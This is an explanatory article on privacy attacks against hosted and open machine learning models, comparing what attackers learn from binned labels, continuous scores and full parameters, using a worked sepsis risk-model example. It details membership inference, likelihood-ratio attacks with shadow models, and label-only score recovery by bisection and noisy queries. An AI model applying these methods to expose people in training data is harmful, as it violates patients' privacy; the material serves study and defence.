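# Privacy attacks on models at three levels of access: binned outputs, continuous scores and full parameters

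## What an attacker can see, and what it wants to learn

A privacy attack on a machine learning model is an attempt to use the model or its predictions to learn something that its owner or the people in its data wanted to keep secret. Research on these attacks developed alongside "machine learning as a service", where a company hosts a model and customers send it inputs over the internet and receive predictions, but never see the model itself. Predictions alone can reveal who was in the training data, and sometimes enough to build a working copy of the model. How much they reveal depends heavily on their form, which can be a precise number, a rounded number, a category, or a yes or no. Some owners reveal more than predictions by publishing the whole model.

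### One patient's query

Consider a hospital model, with invented numbers, that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A real model would have more inputs, but the arithmetic is that of logistic regression, a standard method for risk scores. This model has four parameters, the numbers that training sets: a constant of −7.191, and weights of 0.9 for blood lactate, 0.15 for breaths per minute and 0.03 for age. For a patient of 71 with a lactate level of 3.1 and 28 breaths a minute, the model computes

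z = −7.191 + (0.9 × 3.1) + (0.15 × 28) + (0.03 × 71) = 1.929

The result, z, is the logit. A fixed formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability, here 0.8731. The logit can also be calculated from the probability, because it is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Finally, the software compares the probability with its cut-offs. If "high risk" starts at 0.7, the doctor's screen shows "high risk", as it would for 0.71 or 0.99.

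An attacker's access level is the stage of this chain that it can observe. With binned outputs, it sees "high risk". With continuous scores, it sees 0.8731, or the logit. With full parameters, it has all four numbers and can compute every later step for any patient, unmonitored, on its own computer. The coarsest binned output in ordinary use is the hard label, which gives only the chosen class, sepsis or no sepsis. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output changes from one bin to the next. Here, the boundary of "high risk" is every combination of lactate, breathing rate and age that gives a logit of 0.847.

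Security researchers call access "black-box" when an attacker can only send queries and "white-box" when it has the parameters, though usage varies slightly. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for the states in between. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attacks into "label-only" attacks, where the attacker gets only the predicted label, and "score-based" attacks, where it also gets a confidence score.

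Several formats fall between a bare label and a full score. A model that chooses among fifty diagnoses, for example, computes fifty probabilities that add up to one. Its owner can release only the top k of them, say the three largest. The owner can also round them, so that 0.8731 becomes 0.9, which stands for anything from 0.85 to 0.95. Rounding is therefore a form of binning. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) analyse the full list and two other formats. One is the probability of the true answer alone, and the other is a prediction set, which lists every answer whose probability reaches some threshold but omits the probabilities. The length of the set still carries information, because a long set means an uncertain prediction.

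Hospitals already use tools at several of these points. The Sepsis ImmunoScore takes up to 22 inputs from a patient's record and produces both a risk score and one of four risk categories, according to a letter from the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices. The categories alone are informative. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports a likelihood ratio of 8.3 for the "very high" category, meaning that patients with sepsis are placed in it 8.3 times as often as patients without. Another tool, SEPSys, produces only a colour-coded grade from 1 to 4, according to a trial registration on the site Syfrah. Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Replacing Rothman for Early Detection of At-Risk Patients* explains that staff who use the Deterioration Index, made by the health-records company Epic, see a colour-coded number. Epic's sepsis tool computes a percentage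 in the background. At the hospital that Aquino describes, a pop-up appears once that percentage reaches 6 in the emergency department or 8 on a ward, so a doctor who sees only the pop-up has a hard label.

Commercial services have often returned more detailed outputs. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2016) attacked models on Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, which gave customers a probability for every class but no way to download the model. Models with open weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, give the most access because anyone can download their parameters.

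### Three secrets

An attacker may want the training data, the private input behind a released answer, or the model itself, and different people are harmed in each case. The training data describes past patients, and the model belongs to whoever paid to build it. The private input describes the person the model has just scored, who may never have been in the training data. In the sepsis example, someone who has the parameters, sees the score of 0.8731 and knows the patient's age and breathing rate can solve for the lactate level with school algebra.

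*Membership inference* means deciding whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. The answer can be harmless, but if a hospital built a dosage model from patients with one disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) accepts such cases but doubts that they are typical. It argues that a genuine threat requires near-perfect precision and data that meets strict, often improbable conditions. One condition is that the training set covers the entire relevant population, since otherwise a person can plausibly deny having been in it.

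*Attribute inference* means using the model to deduce an unknown field of someone's record, such as a patient's genotype from the rest of the medical file. Shokri and colleagues point out that if a model has learned a true correlation between visible traits and a genetic risk, anyone can use that correlation to make guesses about everybody, including people who never gave the hospital any data. No owner of a useful model can prevent this. To measure attribute inference, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, therefore count only how much better the attacker does on training records than on records from the general population. They also prove that an attacker who does better on training records can infer membership too, but know of no proof of the converse. This is a good reason to test for membership first, even where membership itself isn't sensitive.

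*Model inversion* means reconstructing training data, either actual records or typical examples. The best-known attack searches for an image that a face-recognition model would assign to one person with full certainty. Shokri and colleagues objected that the search produces an average of a class, which looks like someone only because each class holds photographs of a single person. When they tried it on a model that recognises ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and frogs, the images were unrecognisable. NIST notes that later attacks have recovered individual training records from a neural network's parameters.

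*Model extraction* means recovering a model's parameters, or a working copy of it, from its answers. Attackers often use the copy for further attacks. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, stress that a successful extraction can lead to inversion and the recovery of training data. An attacker who starts with scores can in effect gain a higher level of access.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes papers that use "model inversion" for attribute inference, and others that treat membership inference as a subclass of it.

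### Why models leak

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on the training records. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so training raises that probability for those records. A model that does much better on them than on new records is overfitted, and an attacker can look for the difference. Yeom and colleagues showed that an attacker can simply classify a record as a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold.

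Shokri and colleagues attacked a Google-hosted model that sorted shoppers into 100 types and was right on 99.9% of its training records but only 65.9% of new ones. Of the records their attack identified as members of the training set, 93.5% were members, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack's precision was only 50.3% on a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, which was right on 84.8% of its training records and 84.2% of new ones. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because the model was hardly overfitted and because a model with two classes gives the attacker only one number, since each probability is one minus the other.

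Overfitting explains only part of this leakage. On the same shopping data, two Amazon-hosted models had wider gaps between training and test accuracy than the Google one (47 and 50 points against 34), yet they leaked less. Yeom and colleagues prove that a malicious training algorithm can produce a model that generalises well but still lets an attacker determine exactly which records were in its training set. Not every model trained on sensitive data leaks measurably. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested one foundation model of health records and found no statistically significant difference between the membership scores of patients inside and outside the training set.

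The threshold attack can mistake easy records for training records, because a textbook case of sepsis gets a high probability whether or not the model has trained on it. To learn what probability is high for a particular record, the attacker builds shadow models, which imitate the target but have training data the attacker knows. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a likelihood ratio attack that uses them. The attacker collects data similar to the target's and trains many shadow models (256 in most of the experiments), half on sets that include the record (the "in" models) and half on sets that don't (the "out" models). It notes the logit that each model gives to the record's true answer and fits one bell curve to the "in" logits and another to the "out" logits. Then it queries the target and checks which curve better explains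 the target's logit for that record.

Suppose the 71-year-old did have sepsis. Suppose also that shadow models trained without her give an average logit of 1.0 and those trained with her give 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The observed 1.929 is then about 5.6 times as probable if she was a member as if she was not. This is a likelihood ratio, like those that describe the ImmunoScore's categories, but for membership instead of sepsis.

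According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), the method is still the state of the art for an attacker who can train enough shadow models. Its success depends on how well those models imitate the target. Pradhan and colleagues found that badly chosen training settings weaken the attack considerably, but that an attacker can find good ones by matching the spread of the shadow models' scores to the target's. Keeping the settings secret therefore gives very little protection.

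### What counts as success

Researchers usually test membership inference as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh one, and the attacker guesses which it received. The true positive rate is the share of training records, or members, that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's *advantage* as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

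Most attacks score how likely each record is to be a member, and the attacker chooses the threshold for calling a record a member. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Both measures are averages, and Carlini and colleagues argue persuasively that averages mislead here. An attack that exposes one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has almost no advantage, but the harm to that user is severe. The threshold attack does better on average but cannot reliably identify members. On a model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it guessed right about 60% of the time, an advantage of roughly 0.2. It could reliably identify non-members,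 but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time.

A recommended measure of an attack is its true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the threshold attack found 0.0% of the CIFAR-10 members and the likelihood ratio attack found 8.4%, although their overall accuracies were close, at 59.4% and 63.8%. In a test with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the likelihood ratio attack would correctly identify 2,100 members and wrongly flag about 25 non-members. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) treats this as the standard measure and finds it consistent with the tests that European and British data-protection authorities apply.

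Even this figure needs some care outside the laboratory, where members rarely make up half of the candidates. If one person in a thousand was in the training data, the same attack on a million people would flag 84 members and 999 non-members.

### How many queries, and who chooses them

What an attacker can learn depends on the format of the answers, how many it can get, and whether it chooses the inputs. Zhu and colleagues assume one query, on the record in question. One version of the attack by Shokri and colleagues needs a great many queries, because the attacker has no data of its own for training shadow models. It starts from a random record, changes a few fields at a time, and keeps a change whenever the target's probability for the chosen class goes up. The resulting records resemble the training data closely enough to train the shadow models.

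More queries do not always help. Carlini and colleagues improved their attack considerably by also querying altered copies of an image, similar to those the model might have been trained on. But an earlier attack that queried copies with random noise gained nothing at low false positive rates, even with 100 queries per image.

The hospital tools show that one condition can hold without the other. Epic's Deterioration Index updates every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a full day generates 96 scores, but a person reading the display can't choose the inputs. A customer of a hosted model can invent patients, raise their lactate by a hundredth at a time and watch for the answer to change. This can reveal a hidden score even when the model returns only coarse bins. NIST lists capping the number of queries and looking for suspicious ones among the defences against extraction, but warns that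 motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around them. A cap has no effect on someone who already has the parameters.

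## How much one binned answer hides

The 71-year-old patient's score of 0.8731 is above the cut-off of 0.7, so anyone who sees it can tell that the screen shows "high risk", but no one can work out the score from "high risk" alone. Similarly, the model's four parameters are enough to compute her score, but her score is not enough to find the parameters. An attacker with scores can therefore run any attack designed for categories by first converting each score into its category, and an attacker with the parameters can run any attack designed for scores. So the best possible attack never gets worse as access increases.

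Converting a score to a bin takes almost no computation, so this simulation argument applies to attackers with limited resources as well as to ideal ones. It applies whether the attacker wants to infer membership, recover a private input or copy the model. It also holds if the owner adds random noise before binning, since the attacker can add the same kind of noise. But the attacker must know the cut-offs, and the bins must not depend on information missing from the scores. If a hospital sets its cut-off for "high risk" by looking at its own training patients, the cut-off contains a little information about those patients, and an attacker who sees only scores may not have it.

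### The order of access levels

In information theory, the same fact is the data-processing inequality. Let M be 1 if the record was in the training data and 0 if it was not. The mutual information I(M; X) is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about M. If the score follows from the parameters and the bin follows from the score, then

I(M; bin) ≤ I(M; score) ≤ I(M; parameters).

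Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, use the second inequality to justify studying only attackers who hold the parameters, since any limit on what those attackers can learn also applies to those who can only send queries. They apply the same inequality to the rounding of parameters stored to finite precision.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result about experiments, meaning any observations whose distribution depends on an unknown fact. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if, for any decision, it allows every level of expected loss that the other allows. This is true whenever someone could generate the second experiment's results from the first's, with or without added randomness. For two hypotheses, such as member and non-member, Blackwell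 also proved the converse. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) adds that with two hypotheses the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which here are falsely flagged non-members and missed members.

One output format gives the attacker an ROC curve at least as high as another's at every false positive rate exactly when the attacker could compute the second format from the first. If neither format can be computed from the other, the curves cross, and which format leaks more depends on the false positive rate the attacker will accept.

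All of this concerns the best possible attack, which nobody may know how to carry out. That attack requires knowing the distribution of the observation for members and for non-members. With four bins, an attacker can estimate both distributions by counting how often its shadow models give each answer. With a million parameters, the attacker would have to estimate how a million numbers vary together from perhaps a few hundred shadow models, so in practice it has to use a summary of the parameters. A poor summary can lose more information than binning does. An attack on labels can therefore beat a particular attack on scores in experiments without contradicting any theorem. The method matters a great deal even within one access level. The threshold attack and the likelihood ratio attack both used scores, but only the second could reliably identify members of CIFAR-10.

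Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, conclude that the failure of particular attacks does not show that a model is secure. They measure security by the accuracy of the best theoretically possible attack, and show that this accuracy is determined by a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They also find that discretising can improve security, but this result concerns training data, not a model's answers.

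### One score, binned five ways

To see how much a bin can hide, suppose a model's score for a record follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with variance 1. The mean is 1 if the record was in the training data and 0 if it was not. The attacker knows both curves and sees one answer.

This pair of curves is a standard reference for measuring privacy. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) measure the privacy of a data release by comparing it with the task of using a single draw to tell two such curves apart. They also prove that the combined guarantee for many small private releases from the same data approaches this form.

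At a score of x, the likelihood ratio is e^(x − 0.5). It exceeds 1 when x is above 0.5, so the attacker gets the largest advantage by flagging every record above 0.5. That catches 69.1% of members and wrongly flags 30.9% of non-members, an advantage of 0.383. An attacker who learns only whether the score is above 0.5 can flag the same records, so reducing the score to a yes or no does not lower this advantage.

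At a false positive rate of 0.1% the result is very different. With the full score, the attacker flags records above 3.09, a level that one non-member in a thousand exceeds, and 1.83% of members exceed it too. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the general formula for two bell curves with equal spread. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the best true positive rate at a false positive rate of κ is

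Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + Δ/σ),

where Δ is the distance between the means and σ is the standard deviation. Here Δ/σ is 1. For the sepsis patient, whose two curves have means of 1.0 and 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 2, and the formula gives 13.8%.

An attacker who sees only the single cut can't distinguish between records in the upper bin, which holds 30.9% of non-members. To flag only 0.1% of non-members, the attacker has to pick about one record in 309 from that bin at random, and this strategy is optimal. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) gives the general form of the best test: flag records with a likelihood ratio above some threshold, ignore those below it, and toss a weighted coin for ties, which include nearly every record when outputs are binned.

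The share of members the attacker finds is then the false positive rate, 0.1%, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the top bin, provided that bin holds at least 0.1% of non-members. With a single cut, the top bin holds 69.1% of members and 30.9% of non-members, so the ratio is 2.24 and the attacker finds 0.22% of members. With four bins, cut at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the top bin holds 30.9% of members and 6.7% of non-members, so the ratio is 4.62 and the attacker finds 0.46% of members.

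| What the attacker sees | Advantage | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.383 | 1.83% | 0.50 |
| Four bins, cuts at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.383 | 0.46% | 0.43 |
| Two bins, cut at 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.22% | 0.31 |
| Two bins, cut at 2 | 0.136 | 0.70% | 0.18 |
| Two bins, cut at 3.09 | 0.017 | 1.83% | 0.04 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the record is a member, measured in nats. It is the average evidence each independent observation adds, so it matters most to an attacker who can combine many observations, perhaps from several models trained on the same patients. With the cut at 0.5, such an attacker needs about 1.6 times as many observations as with full scores.

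Moving the single cut from 0.5 to 2 reduces the advantage by almost two thirds but triples the number of members identified at the low error rate. Two bins with a cut at 2 expose more members at that rate than four bins do. A cut at 3.09 reveals as much as the full score would at a 0.1% error rate, although its advantage is close to zero. The position of the cuts therefore matters as much as their number, and an owner who tests only the advantage could easily pick the worst of these formats for the few people it exposes.

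*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) recounts a proof that a whole family of divergences can rank two cases in the opposite order from the advantage. This happens when the full score in the normal example is compared with a source that gives a yes-or-no answer about membership and is right 73.1% of the time. The yes-or-no source has the larger advantage (0.462 against 0.383) but the smaller divergence (0.46 against 0.50), and it catches only 0.27% of members at 0.1% false positives. Neither output can be computed from the other. A model with binned outputs therefore doesn't always leak less than a *different* model with continuous ones. The simulation argument covers only bins and scores from the same model.

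### Where the informative cut lies

Hospitals choose cut-offs for treatment, not privacy, and the same cut-off can hide one patient's membership in the training set while exposing another's. The 71-year-old's logit of 1.929 was 5.6 times as probable if she was in the training set as if she was not. "High risk" starts at a logit of 0.847. By the two bell curves, 98.9% of models trained with her would score her above that, as would 62.0% of models trained without her. Seeing "high risk" therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.6.

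Binning hides her presence fairly well, but the attacker would have learned much more if the screen had shown a lower category, which is strong evidence that she was not in the training data. Only 1.1% of models trained with her would produce that answer, against 38.0% of models trained without her, so it is about 36 times as probable if she was not a member.

In a textbook case of sepsis, the average logits might be 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2. Practically every model would then answer "high risk", whether or not it was trained on this patient's data, so the category leaks almost nothing, while the full score leaks as much as before.

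Engineers call this kind of sorting quantization, and have long studied which bins preserve the most evidence. In *Extremal properties of likelihood-ratio quantizers*, Tsitsiklis (1989) proved that putting thresholds on the likelihood ratio gives the best bins for a broad class of measures, including both the advantage and the divergence. Other groupings, such as putting the highest and lowest scores together, can't do better than the best set of thresholds.

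In the normal example, the ratio rises steadily with the score, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a single cut in the score. Nguyen and Nguyen, in *On Binary Quantizer For Maximizing Mutual Information*, prove that in any such case some single cut gives the most mutual information possible with two bins. If members' scores are also less spread out than non-members', the ratio rises and then falls, and the most informative two bins may be a middle band of scores and everything outside it.

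An owner can use these theorems to calculate the worst case. In the example, no sorting of the score into two bins can have a divergence above about 0.32 nats, which is less than two thirds of the full score's. The theorems don't help the owner find a cut-off that is safe for everyone, because which cut-offs are revealing depends on a record's own pair of curves, and the model uses the same cut-offs for all its patients.

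### At most log2(k) bits

An answer with k possible values carries at most log2(k) bits of information, whether or not the underlying data are normally distributed. It reaches that limit only if all k values are equally likely. The limit is 1 bit for a hard label with two classes, 2 bits for a four-grade risk category, and about 3.5 bits for a probability rounded to one decimal place, which has eleven possible values.

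This ceiling gives almost no protection against a question about membership, because the answer is yes or no and one bit would be enough to settle it. The protection comes from the fact that answers are usually weak evidence. If members and non-members are equally common, the full score in the normal example carries only about 0.16 bits of information about membership. The single cut at 0.5 keeps 0.11 bits of that, far below the 1 bit that a two-way answer could carry.

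The ceiling matters more when the secret is large. An attacker needs about 10 bits to identify one of 1,000 equally likely values of a hidden score, which takes at least ten yes-or-no answers or five answers with four grades. Four parameters of 32 random bits each would take at least 128 yes-or-no answers. Coarser bins raise the minimum number of queries, but they don't limit how much an attacker can learn by continuing to ask new questions.

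Jha, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility*, use mutual information to limit how well an attacker can classify a whole list of candidates. Fano's inequality relates the information lost in a noisy channel to the chance of error. In one of their examples, each candidate is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, and the model's outputs carry 1/c bits of information per candidate. On a long list, the attacker then makes at least one mistake with a probability of at least about 1 − 1/c, which is 90% when the outputs carry a tenth of a bit per candidate.

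This is a weak guarantee, because an attacker who makes one mistake in ten thousand still does a great deal of harm. But the mutual information itself seems to be a useful warning sign. On three image datasets, Jha and colleagues found correlations of 0.955 to 0.996 between their estimates of it and the success of actual attacks.

### A full list, one probability, or a set of labels

For classifiers with more than two classes, Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the attacker's advantage for each of their three formats: the full list, the true answer's probability alone, and a prediction set. They assume the attacker knows how the outputs vary for members and non-members.

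Their starting point is that the advantage is at most √(D₁ + D₂), where D₁ and D₂ are the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the outputs for members and non-members, one in each direction. To calculate these, they assume that the list of probabilities follows a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random lists that add up to one. It has one parameter γ per class. A class's average probability is its γ divided by the total of all of them, and a larger total means less spread. For the full list,

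D₁ + D₂ = Σ (γ_in − γ_out) × (ψ(γ_in) − ψ(γ_out)),

where the sum runs over the classes, "in" and "out" stand for models trained with and without the record, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves roughly like a logarithm for large values.

Three quantities determine the parameters. The first is the calibration error, which measures overconfidence. It is the average probability that "in" models assign to the true answer, minus the answer's real probability, divided by that real probability. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the data itself, as when patients with identical readings have different outcomes. The third is epistemic uncertainty, which reflects how much the model would change if it had trained on a different sample.

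The standard setting of Zhu and colleagues has ten classes, and the true answer has a real probability of 0.5. "Out" models give that answer 0.5 on average and "in" models give it 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in both groups. The formula gives bounds of 0.75 for the full list and 0.46 for the true answer's probability alone.

These bounds are loose. Computed exactly under the same assumptions, the advantage of the best attack on the true answer's probability is about 0.18. Most of the excess is easy to remove with a sharper constant. Farokhi and Kaafar take the same step but get ½√(D₁ + D₂), which lowers the bound from 0.46 to 0.23. They present this as a limit on the probability of a correct guess, but their proof limits the advantage. It can't be a limit on the probability of a correct guess, because a coin toss is correct half of the time even when nothing leaks.

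For prediction sets, the bound equals the one for the full list of probabilities multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. Owners usually use a fixed threshold, which makes the factor 1, so hiding the probabilities has no proven benefit. The factor drops below 1 only if the owner adds randomness, so that a label just under the threshold sometimes enters the set and one just over it sometimes doesn't. With enough randomness the factor goes to zero, but the set also becomes useless to the doctor.

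Prediction sets looked better in the simulations. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, the full list of probabilities leaked the most, followed by the true answer's probability and then the prediction set. The simulation argument guarantees that the full list comes first, because the other two formats can be derived from it. The order of those two was shown only for the settings simulated, since the set also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers and the argument doesn't establish which leaks more.

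The threshold again affected how much the attacker learned. Near 0 the set contains every label and near 1 it is empty, so the attacker learns nothing at either extreme. The attacker learned the most at a threshold of 0.6, close to the average probabilities that the two groups of models give the true answer (0.5 and 0.6).

Zhu and colleagues varied the calibration error and both kinds of uncertainty in simulations, and report that their bounds matched the simulated advantage well. The advantage rose with overconfidence and fell with either kind of uncertainty. The trends were largely the same at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But the simulations drew their outputs from the Dirichlet model that the bounds assume, so they don't test whether that assumption holds.

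The evidence for the assumption is weaker. Fitted curves for the true answer's probability closely follow the data from a small network trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and a larger one trained on STL-10 images. But those fits pool many images of one class, whereas the theory is about a single record across many models. They also do not establish whether the wrong answers behave as assumed. In the Dirichlet model, the full list reveals more than the true answer's probability alone only because "in" models spread the remaining probability more unevenly over the wrong answers.

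Larger datasets need not leak more, even though they reduce epistemic uncertainty and the formula gives more leakage when that uncertainty falls. Zhu and colleagues hold overconfidence fixed while they vary the uncertainty, but in a real model one record's pull on the answer also weakens as more records are added. If that pull and the variance between models both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training records, the formula gives an advantage that falls as 1/√n. This is compatible with Farokhi and Kaafar's proof that, under certain conditions, the leakage through the parameters tends to zero as the dataset grows. Aubinais and colleagues prove an upper limit that falls at the same 1/√n rate for models that depend on the data only through averages. Their limit holds for an attacker with the full parameters, and so also for one with scores or bins.

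## Recovering a hidden score by asking many questions

A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so finding a score to one part in a million takes at least twenty answers. Anyone with an account on a prediction service can easily ask that many questions, but each question must be new.

If the model has no randomness, repeating the same question is useless because the same patient always gets the same label. The attacker has to change the input by known amounts until the label changes. The further a patient's lactate must fall before she loses the "high risk" label, the further her hidden score was above the cut-off.

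### Halving the interval

Suppose the attacker can enter invented patients but sees only whether the screen shows "high risk". The 71-year-old with a lactate level of 3.1 gets that label, but an otherwise identical patient with a level of 0 does not, so the label must change somewhere between 0 and 3.1. The attacker tries the midpoint, 1.55, and gets no "high risk", so the boundary is above 1.55. The next two midpoints, 2.325 and 1.9375, both get the label, which leaves the interval from 1.55 to 1.9375. Each query halves the interval. After twenty, it is 3.1 / 2²⁰ wide, about three millionths of a unit, and the attacker knows that the boundary is at 1.898 to three decimal places.

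Her lactate is 1.202 above that point. Her logit is 1.082 above the cut-off and changes by 0.9 for each unit of lactate, so the distance in lactate is 1.082 divided by 0.9. The attacker doesn't know the 0.9, but it is the same for every patient, so ranking patients by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by their hidden scores.

The shortest route to the boundary usually changes all the inputs at once. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives its length for logistic regression with a 50% cut-off as the logit divided by ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In a linear model, the attacker doesn't need the shortest route and can change any one input that affects the output, but the direction matters when the boundary is curved.

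*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced a way to search for the nearest boundary point using only labels. It was designed to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model's answer changes. The search starts from an image that the model puts in another class and bisects the line between it and the original image to reach the boundary. It then queries many slightly shifted copies of the boundary point, adds up the shifts that land on the far side from the original, and subtracts the rest. The result points roughly straight across the boundary. The search takes a step in that direction, bisects toward the original again to find a closer boundary point, and repeats the cycle.

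For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, bisection to the recommended precision takes about 18 queries, while each estimate of the direction takes at least 100. On one CIFAR-10 network, the median distance that the search found was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. On ImageNet, whose images were about fifty times as large, the search had not converged after 25,000 queries. An attacker who stops early overestimates the distance, because the crossing found so far is farther away than the nearest one.

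### Counting noisy copies

The other method needs no search. The attacker queries many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and counts how many keep the original label. The closer a record is to the boundary, the more often its noisy copies lose that label.

For a linear model, the count converts exactly into a distance. Let m be the amount by which the record's logit exceeds the cut-off, so that its distance to the boundary is D = m / ‖w‖. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input. The logit then shifts by a weighted sum of normal variables, which is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The label survives unless the shift takes the logit down by more than m. With Φ again standing for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, the share of copies that keep the label is

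p = Φ(m / (σ‖w‖)) = Φ(D/σ),

and therefore

D = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the same relation in terms of errors. If a linear model mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its boundary is about 0.23 from the original. In an image of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far as the boundary, yet 99% of the copies keep their label because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the label, and the attacker can use the error rate to estimate the distance to the boundary without finding that direction.

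The drawback is sampling error. With n copies, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope of Φ, which is the height φ of the bell curve at D/σ, gives the standard error of the distance:

σ √(p(1 − p)/n) / φ(D/σ).

Near the boundary, p is about 0.5 and φ about 0.4, so the error is about 1.25σ/√n, or 0.0125σ at 10,000 queries. The error grows to 0.028σ for a record 2σ from the boundary and 0.083σ at 3σ. At 4σ, only about one copy in 30,000 changes its label, so the attacker will probably see no change in 10,000 queries and learn only that the record is far from the boundary.

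The noise level therefore has to suit the distance. The relative error is smallest when σ is roughly two thirds of the distance, where about 94% of copies keep their label. Even then, 10,000 queries leave an error of 1.3%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose the noise level by testing it on a shadow model.

### What each method costs

When noise with a standard deviation of one unit is added only to the sepsis patient's lactate, 88.5% of the copies are still labelled "high risk". The table compares how precisely three methods measure her distance of 1.202. The first two results columns give the width of the remaining interval, and the last gives a standard error.

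| Queries | Bisection | Evenly spaced lactate levels | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000003 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 100 | Below a computer's usual rounding error | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | Below a computer's usual rounding error | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

An attacker relying on noise would need hundreds of billions of queries to match the precision of twenty steps of bisection. The evenly spaced levels do badly because the attacker chooses them all in advance, and most of them fall where the answer is already clear. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) proves a similar general result for signals with few nonzero entries. The error can fall exponentially with the number of yes-or-no measurements if each threshold depends on the earlier answers, but with standard measurements that ignore those answers,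 it can fall only about in inverse proportion to their number.

More categories speed up bisection only until the search closes in on one boundary. With four grades, each answer can carry up to two bits, but near a boundary only the two neighbouring grades appear, so each answer carries at most one bit.

Noise and search are more evenly matched on deep networks, because a search must also find the right direction. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 by how well the resulting distances revealed membership. Noise did better below 300 queries per record. At about 2,500, HopSkipJump did as well as a search that used the model's parameters. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, allowed HopSkipJump up to 15,000 queries, but their results also stopped improving at around 2,500. That many queries cost 25 cents at the price Choquette-Choo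 and colleagues quote. Sending them would have taken less than a minute and a half at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed when Chen and colleagues wrote.

### The scale that labels leave out

Suppose the model outputs only "sepsis" or "no sepsis", with the cut-off at a probability of 0.5, which is a logit of 0. Doubling all four of its parameters doubles every logit and raises the patient's probability from 0.873 to 0.979. But no logit changes sign, so every patient, real or invented, keeps the same label, and no number of queries can distinguish the two models. The same is true with many classes, because the label shows only which logit is largest, and multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor doesn't change that.

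Labels reveal where the model's decision boundary lies, and therefore the ratios between its weights. For instance, the attacker can learn that a year of age counts as much as a thirtieth of a unit of lactate. These ratios are enough to rank records by one model's score, but not to calculate anyone's probability.

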